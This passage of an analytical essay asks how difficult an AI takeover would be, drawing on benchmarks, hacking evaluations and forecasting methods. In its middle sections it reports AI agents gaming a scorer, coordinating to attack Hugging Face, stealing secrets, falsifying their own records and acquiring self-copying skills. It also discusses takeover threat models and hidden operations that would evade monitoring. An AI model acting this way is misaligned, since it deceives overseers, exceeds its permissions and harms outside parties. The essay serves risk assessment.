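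Some governments have passed binding laws, though not in response to these incidents. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of advanced models to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July, however, the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

The autumn's calls for restraint did not stop development, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want governments to go much further and delay superintelligence, and their proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out how. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan.

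In his essay on growth, Kokotajlo suggested judging the speed of the transition by conditions just before the point of no return. People would have more chance to respond if there had been warnings, if the risk alarmed nearly everyone, and if several projects were building different kinds of AI. The world of 2026 meets these conditions fairly well, but its responses took weeks or months and were mostly voluntary. They might be a useful start if takeover is hard, but would probably not be enough if takeover is easy and progress is fast.

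### Preparing for an early or a late date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the common view that people who want to reduce the risk should focus on preparing for powerful AI to arrive soon. The argument for that view is that the danger would then be greatest and the fewest people would be ready. The paper compares how much good a given effort would do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Those dates refer to when AI gains this capability, not to when a takeover would happen.

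In the 2027 scenario, Forethought expects an American company to reach automation first, with no binding international agreement and little time to use AI for safety work. By 2035, governments would have had years to get used to AI, and progress after automation would probably be slower. More researchers and money would be available, but with more people helping, each extra contribution would matter less. By 2045, China would be about as likely as the United States to lead.

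Forethought separates work to prevent an AI takeover from work to improve the future if none happens. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one. To compare the three futures, two researchers each estimated the probabilities that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that enough power goes to people with good values, and that those people don't go badly wrong in developing their values or combining them with other people's. They then multiplied the four probabilities.

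| AI research automated by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(The first researcher's four published figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16.) The two researchers disagree greatly about how good the future is likely to be, but both rate the 2035 world highest. The main problem in the 2027 world is that a few people might seize nearly all the power. By 2045, the main problem is that authoritarian governments have more influence. On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one. If someone could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world, they would do better to focus on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

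Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Donors probably do not, because new projects need time to grow before they can spend large sums well. Work to improve a future without a takeover looks most valuable if advanced AI is more than ten years away, since a takeover is then less likely to make the work pointless. Forethought admits that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. The estimates are too uncertain to base a career decision on, but they show that the early date is not necessarily the best one to work on just because the danger is greater then.

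The likelihood of each date also matters. Ord argues that experts disagree too much to justify confidence in an early or a late date, and that most people should spread their expectations over a wide range. Suppose somebody gives 2027 a 30% chance and 2035 a 50% chance. Concentrating on 2027 would be justified only if their work reduced the risk of takeover in 2027 by 2.2 to 2.6 times as much as it would in 2035.

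## How close current AI systems come to the abilities a takeover would need

Whether to prepare for an early or a late catastrophe depends partly on what AI can already do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities that could make an AI extremely dangerous. Its 21 authors include Kokotajlo, Christiano, and researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. Their examples of extreme harm are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far less than a takeover.

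Shevlane and colleagues expect the worst scenarios to combine several of the nine abilities, and they wanted further research on which combinations are most dangerous. TakeOverBench, a website launched in January 2026, is an attempt to answer that question. The Existential Risk Observatory, which criticised RAND's report, runs it with PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful systems. For most of the nine abilities, the site tracks the best score on a public test. The table, taken from TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*, gives these scores and how old each was in April 2026.

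| Ability | What the AI could do | Test | Best score | Months since last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Break into computer systems and avoid detection | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep them consistent | None | – | – |
| Persuasion | Change beliefs and get people to act against their judgement | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Political strategy | Gain influence among many competing people and groups | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
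| Acquiring weapons | Get hold of existing weapons or help to make new ones | ChemBench (chemical) | 66% | 13 |
| | | Virology Capability Test (biological) | 48% | 4 |
| Long-term planning | Carry out plans with many steps and adapt them | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 |
| AI development | Build or improve AI systems | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is an AI, and whether people are testing it | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
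| Self-copying | Escape, earn money and run copies of itself elsewhere | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |

TakeOverBench combines these abilities into four takeover scenarios. An AI would need seven of the listed abilities to take over using weapons of mass destruction, and six to do so through persuasion. In the third scenario, AI systems in powerful positions collude, which takes planning, situational awareness and political strategy. In the fourth, an AI improves itself until nobody can control it, for which the site lists only skill at AI development.

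Many of the scores were out of date even in April. Three were 13 months old and came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which several generations of models have since replaced. For planning, the site counts a time horizon of 40 hours as 100%, and the score was 12%. On that scale, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured at 16 hours or more in May, would have scored at least 40%. The site shows how old each score is, and its makers want people to run the tests on newer models.

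The tests also measure these abilities only roughly. In MakeMeSay, an AI has to get someone to say a particular word without that person realising that this is the aim, which is very different from recruiting a conspirator. ForecastBench tests predictions about world events. Shevlane and colleagues suggested forecasting as one sign of political skill, but many people who can predict an election lack the skills to win one.

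The biggest problem with these tests is that nobody has shown that an AI that passed all of them could take over. A score of 85% for situational awareness does not mean an AI is 85% of the way to being able to do so. Every large government employs people who would do well on all of these tests, yet no government has taken over the world. A low score doesn't guarantee safety either, because an AI that lacks one ability might get it from a human helper or another AI. TakeOverBench cautions that the scores may not reflect the real abilities and that experts may disagree about the scenarios.

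### Warning thresholds

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, asked a more modest question: when is an AI dangerous enough that its developer should already have costly protections in place? His six thresholds are an AI that could:

- guide somebody with a college education but no relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
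- bring the weapons programmes of moderately funded states up to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023;
- make professional persuasion dramatically more effective for the money;
- raise a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services;
- dramatically speed up the discovery or use of serious software flaws;
- do all the work of a leading AI company's main research teams at a similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress compared with 2022–2024.

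He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Most of the six concern people who misuse an AI. An AI could therefore cross several of them while a takeover remained far out of reach. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

AI may already have reached the persuasion threshold, at least in a single text conversation, since it outperformed professional canvassers and presumably costs much less. It may also be close to the threshold for AI research, given METR's October assessment of Anthropic. However, Karnofsky's comparison is with an older period, and a doubling of speed may not count as dramatic.

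Karnofsky quoted AI companies' own thresholds for biological risk as they stood in 2024. Google's applied to a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. OpenAI had one for a model that gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. He complained that such wording left a lot of room for interpretation, and that the companies' tests were much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood for. An AI that fails an exam on pathogens is probably harmless in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be able to guide an amateur through the work.

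He therefore proposed *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within about a year. If a model passed one, no practical test could rule out the danger, so developers should assume a strong possibility that the danger was real. The inconclusive laboratory trial with beginners, which used mid-2025 models, comes close to the limit eval he proposed for biology.

### Breaking into networks

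The evidence on hacking is much more recent. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before their release. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which takes human professionals about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The next-best model averaged 16.

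Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts in May. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the rise from three to six. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed that attack.

The institute (AISI) then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted route for attackers to find. A security company helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, helped review it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

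On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved this hardened cyber range the first time AISI used it as a test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

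However, the attack was easier than it sounds. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake let the models start further inside the network than intended. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice the intruder and respond. The models also only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network. But AISI calls the results a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them.

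Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the test network may have been more secure than many real ones. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, supports his caution. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

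OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level. A model meets this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's findings supported the rating.

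A Critical rating triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined user can try more than once. Refusals also protect only against misuse by customers, and would not stop a misaligned model from hacking on its own initiative inside the company that built it.

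### Copying itself

An AI that could copy itself onto other computers would be much harder to switch off. AISI tests the separate skills this would require, and success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. TakeOverBench lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current models would probably do much better, but the site had no newer score.

Success at separate skills does not mean that an AI could do the whole job. If escaping and setting up a copy took five steps and the AI had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed about 59% of the time, so a moderate improvement in each skill could turn an unlikely escape into a likely one. An AI that could retry a failed step without anyone noticing would succeed more often.

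### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without being asked to. (An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack with their safeguards reduced. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Astra was not involved.

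Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events for METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one set up a message board on a system they shared. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

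Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answer, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. Some thought that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies, might hold clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack on the company, which began on 11 July. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to beat, so they could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had.

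Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, some from the company's security monitoring. Most of their individual attempts on Hugging Face failed, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, but they made thousands.

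Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, and the attack faded. The investigators do not know why so many stopped at once. The remaining agents had found little useful information about the scorer, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date, but METR's investigation did not cover this.

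### What the agents' cooperation shows

Separate AI agents have organised themselves without instructions, which it was reasonable to doubt they would do before July. They divided up the work, and one of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some joined experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

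That figure suggests that copies of an AI could conspire more easily than if each copy decided independently. It probably overstates how willing agents are in general, since most of the 533 had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

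The agents also learned to falsify the records of what they had done, and the investigators found altered records in about 7% of the runs they studied. The alterations they noticed were small tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but human investigators rely on the same records. METR could not rule out that it had missed larger changes. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI, which was often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account.

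The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AI could seize lasting power. The agents were trying to get a passing score and made little effort to hide from people. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and most of their activity ended when their runs did. They also met little resistance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. If so, the agents succeeded partly because those safeguards were off.

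Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) felt that the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed.

She expects that by about the end of February 2027, the best agents will be able to maintain a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. These agents could bring newer models into it, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI. Eventually they might control how the company built its future systems. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents could seize power over them too.

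One reader doubted this because most ways of taking over by force, such as a robot coup or superhuman technology, would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months covered only the first step, the hidden operation. That answers the objection about timing, but most of the steps to a takeover would still remain. The "50% of the way" figure is also a feeling rather than a measurement, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. The July agents did not need to stay hidden for long, whereas a lasting operation would have to evade people who now know what to look for. Cotra worries that the next group may hide better, so there may not be another warning as clear as this one.

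### Whether the hard part is still to come

The pessimistic reading of this evidence is that AI systems are gaining the necessary abilities one by one. In April, the best model could sometimes break into a weakly defended network. By December, two models could reliably break into a much better defended one, which AISI had expected to hold out into the following year. AI also became more persuasive than expert debaters, and agents learned to cooperate on a large scale without permission. People who assume that the missing abilities are far away have often underestimated how soon earlier ones would arrive.

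A sceptic can reply that AI has advanced fastest where success is easy to check. In hacking, for example, software can check whether an attempt reached its target, so a developer can train an AI on thousands of attempts. Developers cannot train an AI on repeated takeovers in the same way. The abilities still missing may be harder to develop because they involve long projects, physical work and opponents who react, which AI cannot practise as easily.

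The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence both for and against AI agents being able to carry out long projects. New agents read the board and continued others' work, so the project did not depend on how long any one agent could run. A group of agents might therefore manage a much longer project than METR's time horizon for a single agent suggests. But the whole project rested on a false belief about the scorer that the agents did not correct in five days, and it slowed as soon as its coordinators stopped.

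Neither list of abilities covers much physical work. Karnofsky deliberately imagined an AI that acts like a remote employee and cannot do tasks that require physical presence. An AI could therefore cross all six of his thresholds and still not be able to repair a power station. This limitation would matter less if the AI took over and kept people as workers.

The largest gap in the evidence is probably how AI systems perform against alert opponents. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off access. Real attacks are becoming more disruptive, at least with human attackers involved. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that Britain's Department for Work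 and Pensions lost some of its online services for days. Causing such serious damage is very different from governing a country whose people are trying to take back control.

Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks. An AI working for a head of state would therefore need fewer of these abilities. Skill at breaking into networks might be enough for it to make a coup easier, even if it were still far from able to take over on its own.

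## How the difficulty itself could be measured

Most tests of AI measure what a model can do against a fixed target, but the takeover threshold also depends on how security teams, governments, armies and ordinary people would resist, and how quickly. Nobody can find that out by experiment, because the only conclusive experiment would be a real takeover.

Scientists have previously used calculations, rather than an experiment, to rule out one way of destroying the world. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. The first atomic test went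 ahead three years later. An AI takeover would be harder to rule out by calculation because, unlike the atmosphere, the AI and the people resisting it would adapt.

### Claims that somebody could prove wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks predictions of extinction fail a basic scientific test. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said in a CNN story carried by Scripps News. The story contrasts these predictions with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can check whether SpaceX has a working vehicle for the journey or a lander, and it has neither. Forecasts that AI will kill everyone usually don't list required components that could be checked in the same way.

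Soares answers that the details do not matter, because an AI that improved itself would find methods people cannot imagine. Walsh called this sort of argument a catch-22. Xing calls it "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone bases a law on it.

Khlaaf's demand applies equally to reassuring claims. Someone who says that AI could not take over before 2040 should also be able to say what would change their mind. A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true, so her objection is a reason to distrust precise figures, but not to put the danger at zero.

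The sensible response is to look for smaller claims that a test could disprove. Khlaaf, for example, points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's nuclear equipment on a USB drive. Inspectors could check whether a particular site is isolated and test how easily an outsider could get an employee to plug in a drive.

### Whether simple models leave out the danger

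Researchers who cannot run an experiment often build a mathematical model instead. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) argues that a model simple enough to solve may leave out whatever makes extinction possible. The paper compares this to using a model with a stationary Moon to settle whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves.

They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They take no position on whether it is true, and ask only what a model would need in order to test the usual argument for it:

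- The things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, cannot be basic units of the model, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have some way around restrictions, such as acting through other people, copying itself, disabling the restriction or using something its designers did not foresee.

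The model must also be an honest attempt to represent reality, and a team of outstanding experts must be able to find a strategy for the AI and prove that it is close to the best possible. Experts can do this for some versions of poker, but nothing in poker represents extinction. They cannot do it for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Each feature makes a model harder to analyse, so a model with all of them may be too complicated for a proof. Experiments could replace proof, but the informative ones might require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the danger, if it exists, might be undetectable with current scientific methods.

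If Kovarik and colleagues are right, we can infer very little from the lack of a proof, since we would lack one whether or not the danger was real. But their argument concerns what an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal would do. They set aside the question of how much power a disaster would take, which is the one that matters for the takeover threshold. Even a rough answer would be useful, just as insurers can price burglary cover without working out the perfect burglary. Kovarik and colleagues also hope that researchers can split the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model.

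### Breaking a takeover into steps

One way to break down the difficulty is to list every step a catastrophe would require, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply those chances. Carlsmith did this with six premises in 2021 and put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. RAND's researchers used a version of this method without probabilities to look for obstacles on three routes to extinction.

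Suppose a takeover requires five steps and an AI has a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%. The answer changes greatly with the other assumptions, even though a single attempt at a step still has a 50% chance on average:

| Assumption | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Five independent steps, one attempt at each | 3% |
| The AI can attempt each step twice | 24% |
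| The AI can try ten independent plans of this kind | 27% |
| The AI is equally likely to be strong (90% at every step) or weak (10% at every step) | 30% |
| The AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and can attempt each step twice | 48% |

The fourth row shows the effect of correlation. An AI that can fool a company's security team can probably fool its bank too, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. In this row, multiplying the average chances would underestimate the overall chance of success by a factor of ten.

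The forecaster Nate Silver made a well-known estimate of this kind in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won, which does not by itself prove that the estimate was bad. But a candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should rise.

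The method can also exaggerate the danger. If the planner has forgotten five more steps that each have a 50% chance, the estimate falls from 3% to 0.1%. Retries help the AI only if nobody notices the first failure. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who wrote the list.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is the fullest recent list of this kind, but it has no numbers. Its failure-mode analysis traces how harm could spread and what would have to go wrong for nobody to stop it. On the routes that pass through a catastrophe, it describes possible failures of alignment, evaluation, containment, government, intervention and finally recovery. A single effective barrier can interrupt a route if it acts in time. But several barriers may fail together if they depend on the same institutions, information or computer networks, so the number of barriers is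 a poor guide to safety.

They divide the total risk as follows:

**risk of permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × chance that people do not recover + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe**

The last term covers a gradual loss of control, which a list of dramatic steps would miss. The formula also shows why measuring recovery alone can mislead. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and people would recover from 80% of catastrophes, so the first term is 2%. A new safeguard then cuts the chance of a catastrophe to 4%, mostly by preventing the milder ones. People would recover from only 60% of those that remain, which looks worse, but the first term falls to 1.6%.

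### Exercises with attackers and defenders

An exercise can include opponents, which a list of steps leaves out. One team of experts plays the AI or the people using it, other teams play governments, companies and armies, and referees decide what each move achieves. The most useful result would be the level of resources at which the attackers win half the time. Organisers could find it by repeating the exercise and giving the attackers different amounts of money, computing power or inside help.

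The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, but it used them to develop a story, not to measure a threshold. Nobody appears to have published a series large enough to give a win rate. A small series would not be enough, because if attackers won three exercises out of ten, their true win rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Exercises are good at revealing responses that nobody had planned for. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, a retired general playing the enemy sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. But referees can change a result they find implausible, and in exercises about AI they have no real cases to check their judgement against.

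Human players also cannot play an AI that is cleverer than they are. Organisers could partly make up for this by giving the attackers a week to plan each day of the story, or fifty advisers against the defenders' five. That would imitate speed and numbers, the advantages in Karnofsky's argument, but not an AI with ideas no person would have. An exercise can therefore show that human-level attackers would be enough, but if they lose, a superintelligence might still win.

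### Testing real defences one part at a time

Organisations can test many of their defences without simulating a whole takeover. Testers might try to open a bank account for a company that exists only on paper, or persuade an employee to approve an unusual payment. With permission from the people in charge, they can test real staff without telling them when the test will happen. They can then measure how often the attempts succeed, and often how long they take.

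Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring the chance that defenders notice a particular dangerous behaviour in time, and the chance that they then stop it. If the first is 90% and the second is 80%, defenders stop 72% of attempts. Detection counts as timely only if a response could still work. Testers must also record false alarms, because people will soon stop responding to a team that raises the alarm every day.

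AISI has measured attacks this way on test networks, but the networks had no security staff. The obvious next experiment would be to add a team of defenders, both with and without AI.

When one part fails a test, the failure may matter less than it seems. In 2015, undercover American investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Yet bombings of American airliners remained extremely rare. Few people wanted to attempt one, the police caught some of those who did, and the threat of a search may have discouraged others. The screeners' 96% failure rate was therefore a poor estimate of how easy it was to destroy an aeroplane.

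A good result can also mislead. Staff who stop every fake invoice in a test may fail when an AI sends ten thousand convincing ones during a power cut. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about recovery exercises. A city restoring its water supply after a local failure can get help from neighbours who could not provide it after a worldwide failure.

### Asking experts

Where no test is possible, researchers can ask experts to estimate the difficulty. In a well-run forecast, the experts answer the same question separately, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The resulting probabilities have so far differed enormously.

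The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two studies. In one, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The questions covered different dates and outcomes, but that hardly explains an eightyfold gap. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, thinks the spread mainly shows that people are "clueless", though she suspects the lower figure is closer to the truth.

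Other surveys do not narrow the estimate much, and their results depend on whom researchers ask. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites one from December 2024 in which the median probability given for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, and the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 people and concludes that AI researchers mostly seem unconcerned.

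It also depends on what those people know. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that most AI insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, says much the same about AI researchers and nuclear weapons. A panel on the takeover threshold should therefore include people who run power grids, command soldiers and investigate fraud. Large and varied panels are practical, since MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries for a study of which AI risks are most urgent, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The specialists judged information, national security and finance to be the most vulnerable sectors, but a ranking of sectors does not show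 how capable an attacker would have to be.

Surveys could measure the difficulty better by asking experts to assume that an AI attempts a takeover: "Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI with a time horizon of 2,000 hours secretly tried to take control of the American government in 2028. What is the chance that people could still remove them a year later?" Most surveys have instead asked for a probability of doom, which also depends on whether an AI would make the attempt, so two experts who agree about the difficulty may give very different answers. Repeating the question with 100 copies, or a 200-hour horizon, would show how many AIs, and how capable, each expert thinks a takeover would need. No one could check the answers directly, but researchers could give more weight to experts who had correctly predicted the results of exercises and security tests.

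### Forecasting partial milestones

Experts can also predict events that should come before a takeover. Each prediction needs a date and a clear test of whether it came true, and over time the forecaster builds up a record. Cotra's three stages of AI independence from human workers could serve as milestones, as could her prediction that agents will be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

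So far, people seem to have underestimated attackers, at least on computers. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy, for example, was too optimistic. But Zero Energy is only one network, and nobody recorded similar predictions about robots or armies.

A milestone, however impressive, is evidence about how hard takeover would be only if its probability depends on that difficulty. Suppose somebody thinks takeover is equally likely to be easy or hard, and gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if takeover is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. They should raise their probability that takeover is easy from 50% to 75% if the milestone arrives by then, and lower it to 33% if it does not.

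A forecast is also hard to test if it says only that something *could* happen. In his September essay, Homeland Security News Wire reports, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could seize much of the internet in the next six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, using a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers directed by one controller. If no such botnet has appeared by then, he could fairly reply that he only said it could happen, or that companies prevented it because of warnings like his. The forecast could be proved wrong if it specified a sealed test network, the share of machines the agents had to capture, and how long they had to keep them once defenders began to fight back.

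### Agreeing on what to measure

These methods give comparable results only if researchers have the same sort of takeover in mind. *Solving the Right Problem* is a project to find out how far they do, run by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies). The first stage is a systematic review of published threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The team published its inclusion rules in advance and has invited researchers to suggest documents it missed. The review excludes work that only cites or assumes a threat model.

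Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe an AI that improves itself and takes over, while others describe people gradually losing their influence. *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, a post about the project, says researchers often talk past each other because they leave such differences unstated. After the review, the team wants to identify the assumptions people disagree on most, and then assess, for each threat model, whether AI helps attack or defence more. The methods for that second task are still at an early stage, and the research group CARMA lists a vacancy on its *Join our team* page for someone to lead their development.

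A catalogue of known routes would prevent some pointless arguments. Someone who says takeover is easy because people will hand over power may not disagree with someone who says it is hard because armies are strong, since they are describing different routes. But agreement among the researchers would not show that they were right, and a neat catalogue could distract people from unknown routes.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described how such arguments look to a newcomer. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), published on 16 October, he writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had previously worried more about climate change. In January 2025 his main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone.

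Gowers now thinks of the debate in layers. The first contains the objections that occur to everybody, the second the standard replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. He realised that most of his own objections came from the first layer, so he now gives weight to whether an argument survives its best-known reply. He also takes seriously how AI systems have behaved. He had to discard an early draft partly because he had not known the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face attack. He looked harder at the question because many intelligent people disagreed with him, but he does not treat their disagreement as proof. He declines to argue for any particular level of worry.

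His layers suggest a way to find things worth measuring by following an argument until it reaches a question of fact. For example, someone objects that an AI has no hands, and someone else replies that it could hire people. The first person answers that those people would report it. An experiment could estimate how many of them would, and how soon.

Gowers also explains that even a small gain might justify the effort, because cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Homeland Security News Wire warns that calculations like this can make almost any sacrifice look acceptable, because how bad a disaster would be is not evidence of how likely it is. That is a good argument against basing drastic policies on a guess, but a weak one against spending a few million dollars on a measurement to replace it.

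### A study of two routes and one limit

Nobody appears to have combined the five methods to estimate the takeover threshold. A first study could cover two routes to takeover and one limit on extinction. The design below is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

| Subject | What researchers would vary | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
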